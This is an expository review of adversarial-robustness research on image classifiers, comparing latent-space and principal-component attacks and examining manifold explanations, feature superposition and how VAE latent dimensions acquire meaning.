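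The theory in *QEBA* uses the same fraction $\rho$ as above. With $B$ queries and an $n$-dimensional subspace, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) averages about

$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n},$$

where $c$ is between 0.64 and 1. A random subspace brings no benefit, because its lower $\rho$ exactly cancels the gain from the smaller $n$. With 100 queries, the similarity is about 0.02 either way. Li and colleagues found subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions that held half of the gradient's length, compared with a quarter for a random subspace of that size. This doubles the similarity to about 0.04. (The paper says 0.06, which is more than its own formula allows.)

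Gradient components worked no better than two simpler subspaces that need no reference networks. One consists of low-resolution noise smoothly enlarged to full size, and the other uses only low spatial frequencies, which also produce smooth changes. After 10,000 queries on ImageNet, 74% of 50 attacks using gradient components came within a mean squared error of 0.001 of the target image, compared with 74% for smooth noise, 76% for low frequencies, and 50% for HSJA, which searches all dimensions. At a stricter threshold of 0.0001, the rates were 20% for gradient components, 32% for smooth noise, 30% for low frequencies, and 6% for HSJA. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best components in a space of that size.

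A network can also be built to respond only to the top principal components of the data. Suppose its first layer is fixed and keeps only the first 512 components of each image. This layer removes any change along the other components, so an attack restricted to them always fails. But the gradient now lies entirely within the first 512 components, so an $\ell_2$ attack restricted to those is as strong as one that can use every component. The layer also discards any information about the class that the other components held.

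Training can bring the two kinds of component closer together without such a layer. According to *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, earlier work showed that robust training aligns a network's gradients with a small set of the data's principal variations. Conversely, the paper reports that aligning the gradients with selected variations makes a network more robust to gradient-based attacks. If those variations are among the top components, an adversarially trained network should be more vulnerable to attacks along the top components than along the bottom ones. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion and gives another reason to doubt the sentence that assigns 58.74% to the bottom components.

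### Where ordinary adversarial changes fall

An unrestricted attack can use any component, so its changes might show which components matter most to the classifier. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) compared ordinary adversarial changes with on-manifold ones on images of printed letters. The on-manifold changes looked like the transformations used to generate the dataset, while the ordinary ones looked like random noise. Godfrey and colleagues cite this work among studies in which ordinary adversarial changes tend to be perpendicular to the manifold.

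The size of the subspace also matters, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any small subspace. If 500 of 3,072 components represent the manifold, a random change has on average 84% of its squared length outside them. We could say that an attack favoured directions off the manifold only if the share for its adversarial change were clearly higher than this.

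Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images against adversarially trained networks, then compared the eigenvalues of the examples' covariance with those of the original images. The smallest eigenvalues were larger for the adversarial examples, but the largest were not, which agrees with their theory for normally distributed data. They conclude that adversarial training concentrates on directions with little variance and neglects the manifold.

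Raised bottom eigenvalues are weak evidence that an attack concentrates on the bottom components, because the same change is much easier to see in a small eigenvalue than in a large one. If an attack treats all components equally and adds a variance of 0.01 along each, an eigenvalue of 9 rises by about 0.1%, which would be invisible on a graph, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 doubles. The share of the change's squared length along each component would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on how much the original images vary.

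In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) apply PCA to a single ImageNet image by treating its 224 rows as data points. They remove the components one at a time, smallest first, rebuild the image from the rest, and record when the classifier's label first differs from its label for the full image. Using only that point and the classifier's confidence there, a detector could tell adversarial images from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 93.36%, even when it had been trained on a different attack or network.

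This result concerns the structure of each image, so it can't show whether an adversarial change follows the dataset's top or bottom components. The three attacks in the test were also designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten earlier detectors, some of them based on PCA, by tailoring attacks to each one. They also found that patterns that distinguish adversarial examples on MNIST can be absent on CIFAR-10.

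## How latent attacks and principal-component attacks compare

With a linear generator, a latent attack and a principal-component attack can make the same changes to an image, but they produce different adversarial examples because they measure the size of a change differently. A nonlinear generator adds differences that are harder to calculate. The main experiments did not run both attacks on the same classifier with matching budgets.

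### An exact comparison

Probabilistic PCA treats each input as the output of a linear generator plus noise:

$$x = Wz + \mu + e.$$

The code $z$ has $q$ entries and follows a standard normal distribution, $\mu$ is the mean of the data, and the noise $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel. Up to a rotation of the code, the best-fitting generator is

$$W = U_q(\Lambda_q - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2}.$$

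The columns of $U_q$ are the first $q$ principal components, $\Lambda_q$ is a diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average of the remaining eigenvalues. Xiao and colleagues use this model as a linear counterpart of a VAE.

A latent change $\Delta z$ moves the image by $W\Delta z$, a combination of the first $q$ principal components. A unit step along latent coordinate $i$ moves the image by $\sqrt{\lambda_i - \sigma^2}$, so a limit on the length of $\Delta z$ allows larger pixel changes along components with more variance. When $\sigma^2 = 0$, this length is measured in standard deviations, so a change of 3 along a component with variance 9 has the same latent length as a change of 1 along a component with variance 1.

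The two-pixel example from the discussion of single coordinates fits this model, with $\sigma^2 = 0$ and variances of 9 and 1. The classifier's weights are (0.2, 1) and the image starts with a score of 1. The shortest way to the decision boundary depends on the measure:

| What the attack minimises | Change in first pixel | Change in second pixel | Latent length | Pixel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
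| Latent length | −1.32 | −0.74 | 0.86 | 1.51 |
| Pixel length | −0.19 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Each attack outperforms the other on its own measure. The latent attack puts 76% of its squared pixel change into the first component, compared with 4% for the principal-component attack, although both attack the same classifier and can use the same directions. For any linear classifier with weights $w$, the principal-component attack moves along component $u_i$ in proportion to $u_i \cdot w$, while the latent attack moves in proportion to $(\lambda_i - \sigma^2)(u_i \cdot w)$. The extra factor grows with the component's variance, so the latent attack favours high-variance components even if the classifier responds to every component equally.

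Which attack is stronger depends on their budgets. In the example, a latent budget of 1 covers an ellipse that extends 3 units along the first component and 1 along the second. A principal-component attack with a pixel budget of $r$ covers a circle of radius $r$. If $r$ is at most 1, the circle fits inside the ellipse, so the latent attack can reach every point that the principal-component attack can. If $r$ is at least 3, the ellipse fits inside the circle and the reverse is true. If $r$ is between 1 and 3, the result also depends on the classifier. This range is wide for real images because their variances along different components usually differ by much more than the factor of 9 in the example.

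Robustness to one attack therefore gives only a limited guarantee against the other. Here, no pixel change shorter than 0.98 changes the label. Since a latent step can move the image by up to three times its length, this guarantees only that the label stays the same for latent changes shorter than about 0.33. The actual latent distance to the boundary is 0.86, but the pixel result alone isn't enough to establish that.

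With noise, the two attacks also start from different images. The principal-component attack starts from $x$, while the latent attack starts from the reconstruction produced by encoding and decoding $x$. Reconstruction shrinks component $i$ by a factor of $(\lambda_i - \sigma^2)/\lambda_i$ and removes everything outside the first $q$ components. In a larger image with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, a component with variance 9 would keep 94% of its value and one with variance 1 would keep half. The difference disappears only if the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional subspace.

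### Theorems for normally distributed data

Xiao and colleagues extend the comparison to a whole dataset. They assume two equally common classes with means $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and the same covariance matrix. Reversing the sign of every input in one class lets them treat the data as a single normal distribution. The classifier fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to these data and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$. The theorems also assume enough data to learn the true mean and covariance.

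The excess risk is the amount by which an attack raises the average loss of a classifier without adversarial training. Instead of a fixed budget, the theorems subtract a penalty of $L/2$ times the squared length of the change, so a larger $L$ means a weaker attack. If the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional subspace, the proof gives the latent attack's excess risk as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{L-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

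With its own penalty $L_2$, the principal-component attack has an excess risk of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{L_2\lambda_i-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

Every component contributes equally to the latent attack's excess risk, because the generator's stretching cancels the variance. In the principal-component attack, the components with the smallest eigenvalues contribute most of the excess risk. For example, with $L_2 = 2$, a component with variance 9 contributes 0.06 and one with variance 1 contributes 1.5.

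Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives the latent attack's excess risk as order $qL^{-2}$, and Theorem 5.2 gives the principal-component attack's as between orders $(\lambda_q L_2)^{-2}$ and $q(\lambda_q L_2)^{-2}$. The sums in the paper's proofs don't support all of these rates. For large $L$, the latent sum is about $q/L$, which is $L$ times the stated order, and the upper limit in Theorem 5.2 should be of order $q/(\lambda_q L_2)$. The contrast between the attacks remains after these corrections.

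A more serious limitation is that the loss measures how well an input fits the distribution, not how close it is to getting the wrong label. It is the negative log-likelihood, which for these data equals a constant plus half the squared length of the code, measured from the class mean. The worst latent change of length $\varepsilon$ therefore pushes the code straight outwards and raises the loss by

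$$\varepsilon\|z\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2.$$

With 100 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 1$, this averages about 10.5. But moving outwards can take an input away from the decision boundary. If a class has its mean at 2 and the boundary is at 0, the attack moves an input from 3 to 3.5 or beyond, where its label is harder to change. A higher loss of this kind doesn't establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that on-manifold examples are powerful and fool the classifier.

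The same limitation affects their explanation of ordinary attacks. If the data have no variance in some direction, the excess risk of an unrestricted attack is infinite. The researchers take this to mean that such attacks concentrate on directions off the manifold. The risk is infinite because a normal distribution with no variance in a direction gives zero density to any input shifted in that direction, but a neural network with an ordinary classification loss has no such infinite penalty.

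Theorems 5.3 and 5.4 describe what happens when the classifier trains on the attacked inputs. They assume that the budget holds on average across inputs, rather than for each one. Latent adversarial training multiplies every eigenvalue in the subspace by the same factor:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{L}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{L}}.$$

Training on principal-component attacks multiplies eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by

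$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{L_2\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{L_2\lambda_i}},$$

which is larger for small eigenvalues. With both penalties equal to 2, the fitted variances would be:

| Original variance | After latent training | After principal-component training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Xiao and colleagues say that latent training amplifies the large eigenvalues, while principal-component training and ordinary adversarial training (the case $q = d$) amplify the small ones. But principal-component training adds almost the same amount of variance to both components, 0.98 to one and 0.87 to the other. So even in the theory, an increase in the smallest eigenvalue is weak evidence that training concentrated on that component.

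### Attack directions on real images

Xiao and colleagues then looked for the same patterns with nonlinear generators. They averaged the changes made by latent attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, expressed the average in terms of the data's principal components, and plotted the absolute values of the coefficients. The largest values were along the top components. The researchers conclude that latent attacks and principal-component attacks have similar directions.

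As the linear example shows, a generator that stretches its steps along high-variance components will change images more along those components with almost any classifier, so the plots may mainly reflect the generator. A principal-component attack confined to the top 500 components can still put most of its change into the 400th or 500th. Averaging can also hide a component that the attack uses heavily, because opposite changes cancel. If half the images moved 5 units up a component and half moved 5 units down, the plot would show zero.

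The eigenvalues after training also broadly match the theory. The researchers made latent adversarial examples against networks with latent adversarial training. In every class they plotted, the ten largest eigenvalues of the examples' covariance were higher than those of the original images, while the smallest were not. But the smallest eigenvalues were unlikely to rise in any case, because the examples were generated by a VAE, which tends to blur fine detail regardless of what the classifier has learnt.

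### Accuracy under pixel and latent attacks

The main accuracy experiment compared latent PGD with pixel PGD, not with a principal-component attack. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generators were VAEs that also received the class label, with 10 and 128 latent coordinates respectively. For ImageNet, the generator was StyleGAN, a GAN that produces more detailed images. Joint training used both pixel and latent adversarial examples.

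| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | Pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | Latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| | Joint | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
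| | Joint | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| | Joint | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on pixel attacks kept 50.18% accuracy under pixel PGD but only 8.51% under latent PGD. The network trained on latent attacks kept 26.66% under latent PGD and 3.21% under pixel PGD, the latter being lower than for an ordinarily trained network. Networks trained on both attacks kept most of the robustness to each, although on ImageNet their accuracy under latent PGD was 7 percentage points lower than that of networks trained on latent attacks alone.

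The table can't show which attack is stronger in general, because doubling either attack's budget could reverse the ranking. The pixel budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The latent budgets were 1, 0.1 and 0.02, which Xiao and colleagues chose according to the quality of the generated images. Against networks with ordinary training, latent attacks did better than pixel PGD on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where pixel PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, although Xiao and colleagues write that latent attacks did better on both. Pixel PGD was also stronger on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, which is not in the table, the latent attack reduced accuracy to 0.34% and pixel PGD reduced it to 7.31%.

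Even the latent budgets are hard to compare with one another. The paper does not specify the norm used to measure them. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, an MNIST code can move by up to 3.16 in total, which is as far as a typical random code lies from the origin, while a CIFAR-10 code can move by up to 1.13, a tenth of the typical distance from the origin of 11.3.

Reconstruction error probably makes the latent attack look stronger than it is on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues say their VAEs did not model these images well enough and that small latent changes blurred the CIFAR-10 output. They give no accuracy for unattacked reconstructions, so the 3.41% may reflect many images that the classifier would have mislabelled without an attack. Blurring could also explain why latent training restored accuracy to 97% on MNIST but only to 27% on CIFAR-10. They also did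 not check whether the attacked images still showed the right class, relying instead on the class label that the VAE received.

The ImageNet result may be less exposed to this problem. Its set-up comes from an earlier method, dual manifold adversarial training (the joint training in the table). According to a review published by NeurIPS (2020), that method came with a dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, whose underlying manifold is known. If Xiao and colleagues used those images and the generator can reproduce them exactly, reconstruction error can't explain why the accuracy of the network trained on pixel attacks fell to 7.23%. The ImageNet result would then be better evidence than the CIFAR-10 figures are that robustness to pixel attacks doesn't carry over to latent changes. Buzhinsky and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network showed a similar gap.

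These latent results can't be compared directly with Xiao and colleagues' principal-component results because the networks and budgets were different. A latent attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.41%, and an attack along the top 500 components reduced it to 12%. A fair test would use the same classifier, starting images, number of directions and average perturbation length in pixel space for both attacks, and then ask people what the resulting images show. Khine and colleagues' method, which adds the difference between two generated images to the original, would let both attacks start from the real image.

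### What a nonlinear generator adds

Suppose an image is a row of 28 pixels, all black except for one white dot, which is equally likely to be anywhere. A generator needs only one latent coordinate, the dot's position. PCA needs 27 components, all with the same eigenvalue, so no small group of them captures the movement. If the dot moves from the third pixel to the fourth along a straight line in pixel space, the image halfway there has two grey dots, whereas a good generator would move the dot itself.

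Latent attacks have a real advantage for changes like the one in this example, such as a change in the position of a stroke or the pose of a face. Using more principal components doesn't solve the problem. With all 27, the attack can produce the image with the dot in its new place, but it can also produce countless images with several grey dots, and nothing in the attack makes it more likely to produce the realistic one.

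Latent attacks and principal-component attacks differ less when the changes are very small. Near a given latent code, a latent attack is approximately a linear attack with $W$ replaced by the generator's Jacobian. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) uses this approximation. The CIFAR-10 VAE has 128 latent coordinates, so near any code it can move an image in at most 128 of 3,072 independent directions. By Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attack limited to 128 random directions would be about as effective as an unrestricted attack with 20% of its $\ell_2$ budget. If a latent attack does better than this with a pixel change of the same length, the classifier must be unusually sensitive to the attack's directions.

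Latent attacks are more flexible, but they lose the pixel limit that keeps the correct label from changing, and keeping the latent change small doesn't fully replace that limit. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a VAE attack on table records that penalizes the squared length of the latent change. The paper says that this keeps the adversarial example on the data manifold, but the method only guarantees that the decoder can produce the example, which may still be an implausible record.

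Some pixel attacks try to stay within a pixel budget while keeping the image realistic. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses simple operations such as resizing to suppress the parts of the change that leave the data manifold. The paper's hypothesis is that those parts work only on the attacker's own model.

### Whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold

Attacks restricted to likely-looking changes are interesting partly because of an old claim that real images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, while ordinary adversarial examples lie close to it but not on it. Xiao and colleagues trace this claim to Szegedy and colleagues. Later researchers proposed an explanation: a network learns to classify inputs on the manifold and fails on inputs outside it. Supporting evidence includes a study in which a generative model assigned low probability to adversarial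 images.

Adversarial examples can lie off the data manifold without that being the reason they fool classifiers. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that on-manifold ones also exist. Xiao and colleagues also found classifier errors on inputs that stay close to the manifold, though the doubts about their generators apply to this result. Classifiers therefore don't fail only off the manifold. Leaving it also isn't particular to adversarial changes, since even a random change falls mostly outside a small subspace.

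*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* proposes that classifiers might be more sensitive in low-variance directions because gradient descent learns slowly along them. In a linear model with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight error by 0.1 along a component with variance 9 and by 0.9 along one with variance 1. After ten steps, the error along the high-variance component is almost zero, while 35% of the error along the low-variance component remains. If the high-variance components can't separate the classes, the classifier depends on the low-variance ones, and unfinished training leaves it vulnerable along them.

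The two kinds of change may also have different uses in training. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues argue in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues' results only partly support this. Training on latent adversarial examples raised accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images from 74.72% to 78.10%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%. Poor reconstructions could explain the CIFAR-10 drop, since the network trained partly on blurred images.

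Separating the risk from changes within the manifold from the risk from changes perpendicular to it doesn't settle the question either. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* proves upper and lower bounds on the ordinary adversarial risk in terms of these two risks, but the ordinary risk is not their sum. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, a follow-up, tests the theory on real data. It uses an algorithm to estimate which directions lie within the manifold, so its results also depend on an approximation.

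### How much of image space a class occupies

A different explanation starts from the inputs that a network accepts as members of a class, including meaningless ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio:

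$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Here the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. The ratio equals the number of components if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one component dominates. For variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

For a CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial robustness, each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real images of a class had a ratio of about 10, and an estimated dimension of about 20 based on nearest-neighbour distances. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for real images.

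If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, it probably passes close to any photograph of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified region, a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among images with $D$ pixel values. The part of the squared distance that is perpendicular to the ellipsoid averages

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For $D = 3{,}072$, this is about 509 when $d = 20$ but only 2 when $d = 3{,}060$. (The total distance also depends on the ellipsoid's size.) The average squared distance between two random images is 512, so a region with few dimensions is hardly closer to a given image than a random image is.

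Across 18 networks, the higher the robust accuracy, the fewer dimensions the region had and the farther it was from random noise. In the most robust networks, the region still had about 250 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. In a test on one class, the region was also farther from real images in more robust networks. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks resembled a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 307.

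These dimensions are participation ratios, which measure how evenly the samples spread rather than the dimension of a manifold in the usual sense. If a network's probabilities vary continuously, any image above the 0.9 threshold can change slightly in every pixel and stay above it, so the region has the full 3,072 dimensions even for a robust network. The spread also depends on how the samples are made. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, and a small change is enough for an ordinary network to classify it as a cat, so the samples keep most of the noise. A robust network requires larger changes, so its samples can share more patterns. The results show that ordinary networks confidently mislabel noise almost everywhere, but gradient ascent may miss other parts of a robust network's region.

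The fixed threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of at least 95%, but robust networks usually give them 60% to 70%, so for robust networks many real images of a class fall outside the region meant to represent it. The threshold may therefore account for part of the difference between networks.

The figure for people is also uncertain, because Salvatore and colleagues use real photographs to represent everything people would recognise, and people also recognise noisy photographs and drawings. Noise alone wouldn't close the gap, though. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise a participation ratio of 10 only to about 13.

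This work changes the dispute about the manifold without fully settling it. If a class region extends in nearly every direction, most short routes to it will leave the manifold, even if the network has no special weakness off the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues say their account predicts off-manifold examples but isn't limited to them. They also compared the regions' leading components with the principal components of real images and found little more alignment than chance, and only slightly more in robust networks. This gives no reason to expect a classifier to be weakest along the data's top components. But the comparison doesn't test this directly, because the components of noise that a network labels confidently can differ from its gradient at a real image.

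### Interference between features

Adversarial examples can also arise from the way a classifier stores information. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also affects the scores for others.

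Suppose a network must pick the largest of four quantities but can store only two numbers. It represents the quantities by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For the quantities (3, 2, 1, 1), it stores (3 − 1, 2 − 1) = (2, 1) and correctly picks the first. An attacker now changes each quantity by 0.3, to (2.7, 2.3, 1.3, 0.7). The first is still the largest, but the network stores (1.4, 1.6) and picks the second. If it stored all four quantities separately, the attacker could change its answer only by changing which one is largest.

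Stevinson and colleagues used a larger version of this task, in which the correct label is always the group of inputs with the largest sum. This makes it possible to calculate the true label after any change, so no human judgement is necessary. The best change for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(v_k - v_j),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the directions that represent the classes. With six classes in two dimensions, PGD's changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to this prediction, and with 90 classes in 30 dimensions it was still 0.92. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

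In the version with independent features, the data can contain any combination of values between 0 and 1, so there is no low-dimensional manifold for an attack to leave. Adversarial examples still occur, so an attack doesn't need to leave a manifold to work. However, each value also has a set chance of being zero, so a small change to every entry could still make an input unusual.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues replaced the last layer of a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. Networks with narrower bottlenecks kept a smaller share of their accuracy under attack, but they were also less accurate without an attack, at 54% with two dimensions and 81% with ten. Images that a network classifies less reliably are often close to its decision boundary, which makes them easier to attack whatever the cause. The attacked images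 changed the original transformer's scores in similar ways but did not make it choose the wrong label, so the experiment doesn't show how much interference contributes to an ordinary network's vulnerability.

Adversarial examples can also occur without interference. A network that learnt to add numbers and give the remainder after division stored its features at right angles, yet small changes to its inputs still fooled it. Its training inputs marked each number with a single 1 among zeros, while the attack changed many entries by fractions, so these adversarial examples were clearly off the manifold. They could be constructed without gradients, directly from the frequencies that the network used in its calculation. For one input, this took a change of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD. After certified training, which aims to guarantee correct labels for changes up to a set size, attacks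 needed larger changes, but those that succeeded still exploited the same frequencies.

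## What a latent dimension means

Someone who calls latent dimension $j$ "age" may mean that changing $z_j$ changes how old a generated face looks, that $z_j$ predicts a person's age, or that $z_j$ changes nothing except age. Each claim needs its own test, and a dimension can pass one and fail another. The axes are also partly arbitrary, because many generative models with different axes produce exactly the same images.

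### Three claims and their tests

An experimenter can test whether $z_j$ changes apparent age by drawing many codes, changing only $z_j$ in each, and asking people to judge the age of each generated face before and after the change. A single traversal isn't enough, because the same step may make some faces look older and others younger.

The prediction test requires photographs of people whose ages are known, but no generated images. The experimenter encodes the photographs, fits a model to predict age from $z_j$ alone, and measures its error on other photographs.

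To test the claim that $z_j$ changes only age, raters look at the same pairs of images as in the first test and judge whether anything else changed, such as glasses, hair or expression. This claim is the hardest to establish because the test covers only the attributes that somebody thought to check.

Suppose that a face's apparent age in years is $40 + z_1 + 10z_2$, where both coordinates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A unit step in $z_1$ raises every face's apparent age by one year. But $z_1$ accounts for only 1/101 of the variance in apparent age, so it is almost useless for predicting it.

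A coordinate can also predict an attribute that it doesn't affect. For example, if $z_3$ controls only the background, and the older people in a photo collection mostly posed indoors, then $z_3$ predicts age. This is possible because the codes of real photographs can have correlated coordinates. If the experimenter instead draws every coordinate independently, a coordinate that never affects apparent age can't predict it. Repeating the prediction test on such random codes therefore shows whether the prediction depends on correlations in the photo collection.

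A coordinate that makes faces older and also adds glasses can pass the first two tests but fails the third. If an attack along it changes a smile classifier's label, the attacker can't tell whether the added age or the glasses caused the change. A coordinate that has no effect on the image passes the third test trivially, so that test is informative only together with the first.

### Why the data do not pick out the axes

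Let $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let $Q$ be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. Define a new code and a new generator:

$$z' = Qz, \qquad G'(z') = G(Q^\top z').$$

The new generator $G'$ undoes the rotation of the code before producing an image, so $G'(z') = G(z)$. The rotated code $z'$ also follows a standard normal distribution, because the density of that distribution depends only on the length of the code. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, and we cannot use training data to choose between them, however much we have.

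The coordinates can nevertheless mean different things. Suppose that $z_1$ controls age and $z_2$ controls hair length. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises both original coordinates by 0.71, which makes the face older and its hair longer. Raising $z_2'$ makes the face younger and its hair longer.

The same rotation affects comparisons between groups. If the average codes of two groups differ by 1 along $z_1$ and not at all along $z_2$, they differ by 0.71 along each new axis (with opposite signs). If the averages instead differ by 0.1 along each of 100 coordinates, some rotation puts the whole difference of 1 on a single axis. The number of dimensions along which the groups differ depends on the choice of axes, but the distance between their averages does not.

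A different prior doesn't solve the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, where "disentangled" roughly means that each coordinate corresponds to one factor of variation in the data. For any prior with at least two independent coordinates and a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$ but make each entry of $f(z)$ depend on every entry of $z$. For coordinates that are uniform between 0 and 1, one such function converts each coordinate to a standard normal value, rotates the resulting vector, and converts each entry back to a uniform value.

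Images alone don't determine whether a method should recover $z$ or $f(z)$. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data doesn't help, whereas even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier can approach the right answer with unlimited labelled data. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible data source, but methods with inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) can still work, provided that those preferences match how the data arose.

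### Why VAEs favour some axes anyway

The standard VAE favors some rotations of its latent space over others, although its designers probably didn't intend this. Its encoder's distribution over codes for an image (the approximate posterior) is diagonal, so the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that this restriction breaks the symmetry between rotations.

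They illustrate it with a linear decoder that turns two latent coordinates into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y).$$

If the noise variances are $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the noise causes an average squared error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$ in the output, where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. Training penalises small noise, so the VAE can't make both variances tiny. With the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ fixed at 1, the error is smallest, at 24.5, when the noise is low in $x$ and high in $y$.

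After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the squared lengths of the decoder's columns become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error for this rotation is 52.4. The rotated model reconstructs noiseless codes just as well, but now neither coordinate is unimportant enough to encode less precisely. Across rotations, the error is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. In the example, this happens about 5 degrees from the original axes, where the error falls to 23.2.

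In a linear VAE, the latent axes that training favours are the principal components. In a nonlinear VAE, this preference acts separately around each code, so the favoured axes are close to the local principal directions. If two perpendicular directions change the image by equal amounts, every rotation of the pair gives the same error, and training favours none of them. The mechanism separates directions by how much they change the image, not by human concepts, so "age" may be a mixture of several directions.

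Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by allowing the noise in different coordinates to be correlated. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes with known size, position and rotation, a $\beta$-VAE (a VAE that multiplies the penalty on the code by a number $\beta$) scored 0.33 out of 1 for disentanglement. With correlated noise it scored 0.12, about the same as the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The diagonal posterior, which keeps the noise uncorrelated, therefore helped, but a score of 0.33 is still far from one factor per coordinate.

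### How reliably training separates the factors

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how well VAEs separate factors in practice. They ran six VAE variants on seven datasets, with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.)

The choice of model variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a favorable seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unfavorable seed. A claim about what dimension 7 means therefore applies only to one trained model, because retraining the same network may give dimension 7 another meaning.

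The researchers also could not find good models without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free measures were poor guides to disentanglement. They then tried choosing settings with one labelled dataset and applying them to another. When they used the same disentanglement score on both datasets, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one 59.3% of the time. When they also changed the score, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

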